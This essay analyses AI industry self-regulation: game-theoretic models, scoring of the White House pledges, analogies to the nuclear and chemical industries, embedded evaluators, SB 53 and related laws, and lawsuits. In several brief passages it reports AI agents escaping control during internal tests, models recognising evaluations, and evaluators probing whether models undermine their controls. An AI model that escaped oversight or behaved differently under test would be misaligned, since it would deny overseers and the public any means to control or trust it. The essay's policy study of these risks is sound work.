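*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a more elaborate game to compare voluntary promises with a blanket rule. Two developers race over many rounds to finish a product. A developer that skips safety precautions saves their cost each round and moves faster, but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. In each round the developers share the market's income in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize.

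Suppose two developers are competing, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If both are unsafe, they win prizes 1.5 times as quickly but keep them only when they avoid a disaster. They are better off than if both were safe only when the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes racing attractive at much higher risks. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, where developers copy whoever is doing well, unsafe behaviour spreads when the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off safe but tend to race anyway.

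Under the blanket rule, any developer that behaves unsafely may suffer a penalty that slows it down. Under the voluntary system, two developers may first agree to be safe, and only one that agrees and then cheats can be punished. A developer that refuses to agree can race openly without penalty. Either an outside institution or the other developer can impose the penalty, though the other developer slows itself somewhat by doing so.

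The voluntary system did better than the blanket rule in two situations. When the risk was low and punishment was effective and required few resources, the blanket rule suppressed risk-taking that benefited the developers, while the voluntary system did not. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the voluntary system also produced less unsafe behaviour when punishment was weak or required many resources. At higher risks, developers mostly acted safely under both systems.

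The second result is surprising because a developer can avoid all penalties by refusing to promise. But in the main version of the model, developers that promise are careful only with others that promise, and they race against any that refuse. Refusing therefore gives no advantage over them, which is the reasoning behind the matching promise. Han and colleagues report similar safety in a variant where committed developers are safe whatever their rivals do, so the matching may matter less than the penalties. When punishment is inefficient, some developers break their promises to be safe.

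The model's conclusion about low risks assumes that the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, which fits AI badly. At a 10% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn about 1.35 times as much as two safe ones. But if a disaster also did outsiders harm worth two and a half times the prize, that advantage would disappear. An engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid could do far more harm than that. The model is better evidence that voluntary promises need penalties than that developers should be free to refuse them.

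### The White House pledges, scored

The pledges companies made to the White House from 2023 had no penalties and no monitoring system. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

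The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

Companies scored best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full credit, but the eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero and none receiving full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

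These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the pledges didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The method can also give companies too much credit. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges.

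All sixteen companies published accounts of what their models could do, which helps sell those models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models. Still, the companies competing hardest at the frontier scored best overall, so rivalry evidently did not stop them from keeping easy promises. The study cannot show whether they would keep harder ones, because none of the pledges required a company to hold back a model.

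### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry offers an older example of companies promising to police themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to adopt the codes, but in its early years the programme relied on companies to report their own progress. The association could expel a member that did not comply, though it was not known to have done so.

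Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and industry, then measured whether companies improved against that benchmark. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

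The companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Responsible Care may also have worked better for some dangers than others. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership reduced accidents. If both results are right, a plausible explanation is that an explosion at one plant embarrasses the whole industry, while somewhat excessive pollution from one plant attracts little notice.

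American nuclear operators had a stronger scheme. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on interviews and documents, describes regular inspections by teams that included staff from other utilities. The teams examined how people ran each plant and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the chief executives as a group, and the executives disliked hearing that their own plants were among the worst.

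Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in safety, and unplanned reactor shutdowns did fall steeply during the 1980s. His evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in one respect, because every operator belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its requirements in the same period.

His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure was not enough on its own. INPO knew more about the plant than the regulator did but could not close it, and it criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left.

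INPO had inspectors, a penalty that mattered to executives and the backing of a regulator, while Responsible Care had none of these in its early years. Nuclear operators also knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each had a direct interest in how the others behaved. In the second table's terms, they mostly feared an accident.

AI companies have some of this shared exposure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, legislators and journalists asked about every leading company's models. But unlike AI companies, the American electric utilities in INPO were mostly regional monopolies at the time, so a utility that helped another run its reactor safely did not lose customers to it. INPO shows that an industry can police itself when backed by a regulator, but not that direct competitors can.

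### The employees' letter

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for outside help with the problem. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, and its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

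The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a phrase quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and signing did not commit anyone to slowing their own work. According to Axios, they said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

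People in a prisoner's dilemma could reasonably make this request, but it also suits anyone who would rather not act first. The letter is good evidence that many employees wanted restraint, but weaker evidence of what their employers wanted. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If he meant it, Meta may have been more like the eager rival Karnofsky describes than its chief scientist's signature suggests.

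### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought that within six to twelve months more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

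He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, and report incidents.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

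Amodei was not calling for a halt, and he did not want a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. The order of the steps fits the payoff tables. A matching promise is useless if neither company can tell whether the other is keeping it, so verification has to come before any agreement on pace.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but expected that research would not slow and that companies might only withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise inside a company, as the one at OpenAI did in July.

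Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on progress could protect a leader's position. But Karnofsky's point about offering a draw also applies, since a proposal to slow down would be easier to dismiss if it came from a company that was losing. Anthropic's lead makes its offer both more credible and more self-interested, and outsiders can't separate the two from the essay alone, though they can look at what the company did next.

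### Letting the evaluators in

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was a poor test of independence because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

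The companies also hesitated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to its work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it only removed confidential information.

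On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six people from METR. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares the METR team's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

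| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, according to the needs of the assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free discussion with approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
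| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but may require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| If the company withholds something | METR can say publicly that redactions were excessive | Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes another restriction on Apollo. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

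The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish findings.

OpenAI has kept only part of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It may do so, but Anthropic gave METR something much closer to employee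 access a month earlier, so OpenAI could have offered more.

An earlier dispute makes the limits on conversation more worrying. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on frank conversations would learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

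Evaluators of AI models may be more useful for checking promises than for predicting danger. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results provide little information about how a model will behave outside the test. Checking whether a company did the monitoring it promised is much easier, and a rival considering a matching promise would need that information.

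But the arrangements give rivals little of that information. METR works at both companies, but Anthropic keeps its model architecture from the embedded team, partly because evaluators may also work elsewhere. METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the team sees either. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they also mean that Anthropic will learn whether OpenAI is being careful only from what evaluators are free to publish. By contrast, INPO's operators had few customers to lose to one another and could hear each other's grades in the same room.

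Progress on Amodei's other two steps has been slower. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September is voluntary, and OpenAI was still proposing shared thresholds on 30 November, which suggests that the companies had not agreed on any. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that month. Evaluators can now embarrass a company that breaks a promise, if the company doesn't redact too much of what they report, but they can't fine it or stop a training run.

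## Whether company rules prepare the way for law or delay it

Outside evaluators can embarrass an AI company, but only a government can fine it or order it to stop. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have attached legal duties to the kind of safety policy that companies first published voluntarily. One view is that the companies helped legislators by trying out a practice that could then be required. Another is that the companies' promises reduced the pressure to legislate, so the laws came later and required less than they otherwise would have.

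### From frameworks to statutes

The order of events fits the first account. METR proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks by May 2024. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which builds on the group's report, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. By then most leading developers had a framework, so legislators could require something familiar. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise what it and other companies already did.

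The idea has since become a legal requirement for the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with these laws, acknowledges METR's proposal as an influence.

The three sets of rules treat a company's framework as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign |
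| Having a framework | Large developers must publish one | Much as in California | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Following it | The developer must comply with its own text | Much as in California | Signatories must carry it out, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable |
| Revising it | Yearly review; after a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Much as in California | Assessment at least every 12 months; a changelog saying how and why; update to the AI Office within five business days |
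| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None for breaking the Code itself, but fines under the AI Act behind it can reach 3% of worldwide turnover |

SB 53 requires a framework from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model above the state's compute threshold. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles dangers from models that only its staff use. Developers must also send the state's emergency office a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also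 requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers.

But California lets the companies decide both parts of an if-then commitment, where the thresholds should be and what must happen when a model crosses one. It made the practice of publishing a framework mandatory, but not the promise to hold a model back that made the early frameworks interesting.

Earlier bills were stricter. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of the text with duties modelled on California's law. State bills became less demanding while company frameworks were spreading. Industry lobbying probably explains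 much of that, but the trend fits poorly with the view that voluntary practice leads steadily to stronger law.

The European rules go furthest, because signatories agree not to proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for that judgment, though the AI Office can examine them. By December 2023, when only a couple of companies had frameworks, EU negotiators had already settled the underlying duty to assess and reduce severe risks. Company practice therefore probably explains the form of these laws (a document that each company writes itself, with thresholds and regular updates) better than it explains why the laws exist.

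### Pledges in place of law

The second account draws mainly on events in Washington. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledges, told Sanger (2026) that the administration knew they would not be enough, and that President Biden therefore followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has an interest in saying so, and he has since consulted for Anthropic. But the dates support him, since Biden signed the order about three months after the first pledges. The order required companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

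In 2026 the White House again asked for voluntary cooperation, this time with no plan to follow it with law. In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let federal agencies examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pressed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among those who welcomed the final version. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

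Companies made the same kind of promise before a binding order in one administration and alongside a refusal to regulate in another. This suggests that what officials already want matters more than the promise. Trump's administration had opposed most AI regulation before any company offered it a pledge in 2026. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override them, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The pledges may have made his position easier to defend, but they are unlikely to have caused it.

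Company rules could do harm overall if they make a law less likely to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would prevent 60% of the expected harm and has a 50% chance of passing if companies publish no rules. Suppose also that company rules would prevent 10% of the harm, but only if no law passes. The rules would then do harm overall if they lowered the law's chance of passing below 40%.

| Effect of company rules on the chance of a law | Calculation | Harm prevented |
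|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 0.5 × 60% | 30% |
| They raise it to 60% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% | 40% |
| They lower it to 40% | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% | 30% |
| They lower it to 20% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% | 20% |

On these figures, company rules are worse than nothing if they reduce the chance of a law by more than ten percentage points. If they prevented 30% of the harm instead of 10%, they would be worth having unless they ruled out a law completely. Displacement is therefore a much stronger objection to vague pledges than to demanding ones. Vague pledges are the easiest to obtain in time for a signing ceremony, but they prevent little harm to make up for any law they delay.

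### The case against company rules at any date

Oliver Habryka objects to the broken promise in Anthropic's policy, but he also thinks that work on such policies diverted effort from regulation. In 2023 not many people understood tests for dangerous abilities well enough to draft a rule about them. If one of them spent the year refining a company's thresholds, that person was not available to help a legislature. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh charges that Anthropic's staff argued for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. If so, the loss was larger, because some of the effort worked against regulation.

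This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much effort company policies drew away from regulation, or what that effort would have achieved. Some of the work on policies also helped regulation. METR wanted companies to lobby for regulation as well as adopt policies, and California's legislators could copy the structure of a framework only because somebody had written one. Still, if regulation in 2023 mainly lacked political attention rather than technical drafting, Habryka's point holds even if all the work on the policies was useful.

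Advocates of mandatory audits offer a more general argument, which does not depend on anyone's conduct in 2023:

1. A company that suspects its model is unsafe loses ground to its rivals if it delays the release.
2. A company that writes its own rule can weaken it when that loss becomes too great.
3. A duty to publish or follow the rule does not prevent this, because the company still chooses what the rule says.
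4. Therefore somebody outside the company must set the standard and be able to refuse a release.

In the fullest versions of this proposal, a government sets a safety standard, an independent auditor checks each new model against it, and a regulator can block a model that fails. Developers must also report incidents after release. The rules would apply at first only to the ten or so largest developers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Hürriyet Daily News that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that government must be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

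By this argument, governments also need not wait for a mature science of safety before they regulate. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators all began before their fields had one, and companies then paid for much of the research because they could not sell their products without it. On this view, a company's own rule is the wrong tool because it puts too little pressure on the company to produce the missing science early on and gives way to competition later.

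This is a good argument against relying on company rules, but a regulator would face several of the same difficulties. Someone would have to decide what probability of each harm is acceptable. Models increasingly recognise tests, which would mislead an auditor as easily as a developer. Few organisations can do the audits, and many of those depend on AI companies for access or income. A legal standard would also be harder to correct than a company's own rule, though advocates propose an expert committee that could regularly loosen or tighten it.

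Regulators in other industries still depend on companies even where the law requires the regulator's approval. Sanger points out that Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated much of the detailed certification work to Boeing's employees. Congressional investigators criticised this arrangement after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. AI regulators would probably rely on developers' staff at least as heavily at first.

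A check before release would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. OpenAI's voluntary framework had much the same gap. A legal standard could cover training and testing as well, but the regulator would need access to models throughout development. Embedded evaluators are now trying out a similar arrangement. So even for someone who accepts the argument for mandatory audits, voluntary arrangements are useful in the meantime, provided they don't make the law less likely.

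### When a promise becomes enforceable

Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, reported the delay itself and then lengthened the interval between tests. If SB 53 had been in force and the three-month interval had been part of the company's framework under that law, the delay would have been a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. A lawyer drafting the next version of the framework would have good reason to replace "every three months" with "regularly".

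SB 53 thus makes it riskier to commit too early. A company that promised the wrong thing used to risk embarrassment until it rewrote the promise, and now it also risks breaking the law in the meantime. It can still rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a firm promise riskier to write but not much harder to drop, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of early commitments want. A company can also lower its legal risk by keeping its promises vague, because vague promises are difficult to break.

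The fine alone is too small to explain much caution. If each late test counted as one violation, four in a year would cost at most $4 million, which is trivial for a company that trains leading models. Its lawyers would worry more about a public finding that it broke a safety law, and about plaintiffs using that finding in other cases. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them. That discourages empty boasts as well as precise claims. But a sincere promise about the future isn't false just because the company later changes its mind.

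OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators and kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside it. The new document is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI said at publication that the document applies the relevant parts of the older approach to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those requirements. Keeping these more ambitious promises in a separate document plausibly makes it harder for California to enforce them under SB 53.

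The clearest comparison is on hacking, where the highest of the legal document's three levels closely follows the definition of a critical model that GPT-6 Astra met in September. Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model meets that definition, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document does not require this. It says only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. Other passages also give OpenAI discretion. It estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", "may" ask outside experts for advice, and applies the process to models used only by staff "in some cases".

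That fits the idea that promises become vaguer when they are enforceable, but the law also made OpenAI's rules broader. The legal document covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework's severe harms start at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires signatories to address. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The company has not yet set any levels for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory, so the law has so far brought the category back with few specific requirements.

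OpenAI also made some firm procedural commitments. It will reassess the document at least every 12 months and publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update. Every six months it will decide whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, though it can skip an update if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This fits the earlier argument that procedural promises are safer to make early, and these are also the promises that the laws spell out.

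Anthropic also has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that it went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had removed the first three from its website. The company publishes an itemised changelog, which goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but readers can't check it against the missing texts. Keeping the old versions online would cost Anthropic almost nothing.

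One change at Anthropic seems to contradict the prediction. The company moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. If the wording stayed as firm, those commitments became easier for a government to enforce. Zhu counts this as a relocation and notes that Anthropic did not mention the connection between the two documents in its account of the revision, so people who relied on the older policy could easily think the commitments had disappeared.

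Neither case can show that companies write vaguer rules when the rules are enforceable. OpenAI's voluntary framework was already loosely worded in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the general duty to pause. There is also no version of either compliance document written without the threat of penalties to compare it with. The best evidence would come from a company that used one framework as both its voluntary policy and its compliance document and rewrote it when the law took effect, but several other things would have changed at the same time.

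The duty to justify revisions has not visibly made them clearer either. In Zhu's data, companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. The sample is very small and includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies, which the companies have since supplemented with separate legal documents. Still, the result fits the wording of the laws, which let a company justify a revision in general terms, or say how a framework changed, without listing each promise it altered.

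### The Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Under it, each company adopts internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and gives an internal team the authority to ensure the controls work. An outside auditor evaluates the controls and the team, and an independent board committee oversees the team and reviews the auditor's reports.

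The second layer addresses a weakness. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives pressed for faster testing. A team with real authority might have been able to insist on stronger checks. Sanger thinks this accord goes further than Biden's pledges because of the outside experts.

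But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls exist and work as described, even if the company chose weak ones. The announcement also included no penalties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of the technology included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission.

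The commission is the most likely enforcer, because it can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, sees this as an advantage of public commitments. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as models change, while the commission gives the government some way to punish broken promises. It also likes that companies can choose an auditor without government licensing. But Anthropic first chose an evaluator with which it already ran a joint business, which is a reason to be less enthusiastic about that freedom.

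Despite its support, Cato objects that the document doesn't say who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what sanctions might follow a bad one. Cato fears that this gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies it dislikes. A new developer that never signed would not be bound unless courts came to treat the commitments as the industry's standard of care, which could take years. Flexibility therefore has a disadvantage for the companies too, since they don't know what will happen if they fail to keep their promises.

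The administration has since added dates. Companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House says only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but notes that nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one. Outsiders can still use the dates to see whether the companies have acted on time.

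A day after the White House set those dates, several of the same companies signed a much looser document in London. The Ditchley Foundation, which promotes British-American relations, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles after King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. One principle calls for rigorous testing of AI abilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and another for keeping humans responsible for decisions such as whether to kill, convict or deny medical care, according to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026). Others concern education, satisfying work and the fair sharing of benefits.

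The document does not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are closer to the statements of principle that companies published before 2023 than to a safety framework. They might still help bring about legislation, because Britain will soon take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the summit in November 2027. If that effort fails, governments may be tempted to point to the principles instead.

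### Congress and the first lawsuits

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI in early December 2026. Congress was at an impasse in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The task force's report was only advice, and Congress had passed no law based on it when the technology moved on. That weakens the case for waiting that some would draw from Johnson's remark.

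A Democratic-led Congress takes office in January 2027, and people in the industry have begun to put proposals to it. LaCasse describes proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, whose seven-point plan would create a separate AI regulator and require safety disclosures. Trump still opposes federal legislation, so any strong bill would probably need enough support to override a veto.

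California appears to have announced no penalties under SB 53 by early December, and the RAISE Act's main duties had not yet taken effect. The first major state action over a loss of control relies on older law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. SB 53 may still matter in that case, because California's unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a separate private suit over the same attack cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the models acted autonomously.

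California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

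The suit also suggests that a duty to disclose does not give a state all the information it wants. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

If California wins, the effect on what other companies write would depend on the legal ground. If the state wins because OpenAI's assurances were misleading, other companies may promise less, as the argument about enforceability predicts. Public nuisance does not depend on what a company promised, so if the state wins on that ground, a company could not protect itself by making its safety framework vaguer. A record of careful precautions might then become more useful to it in court.
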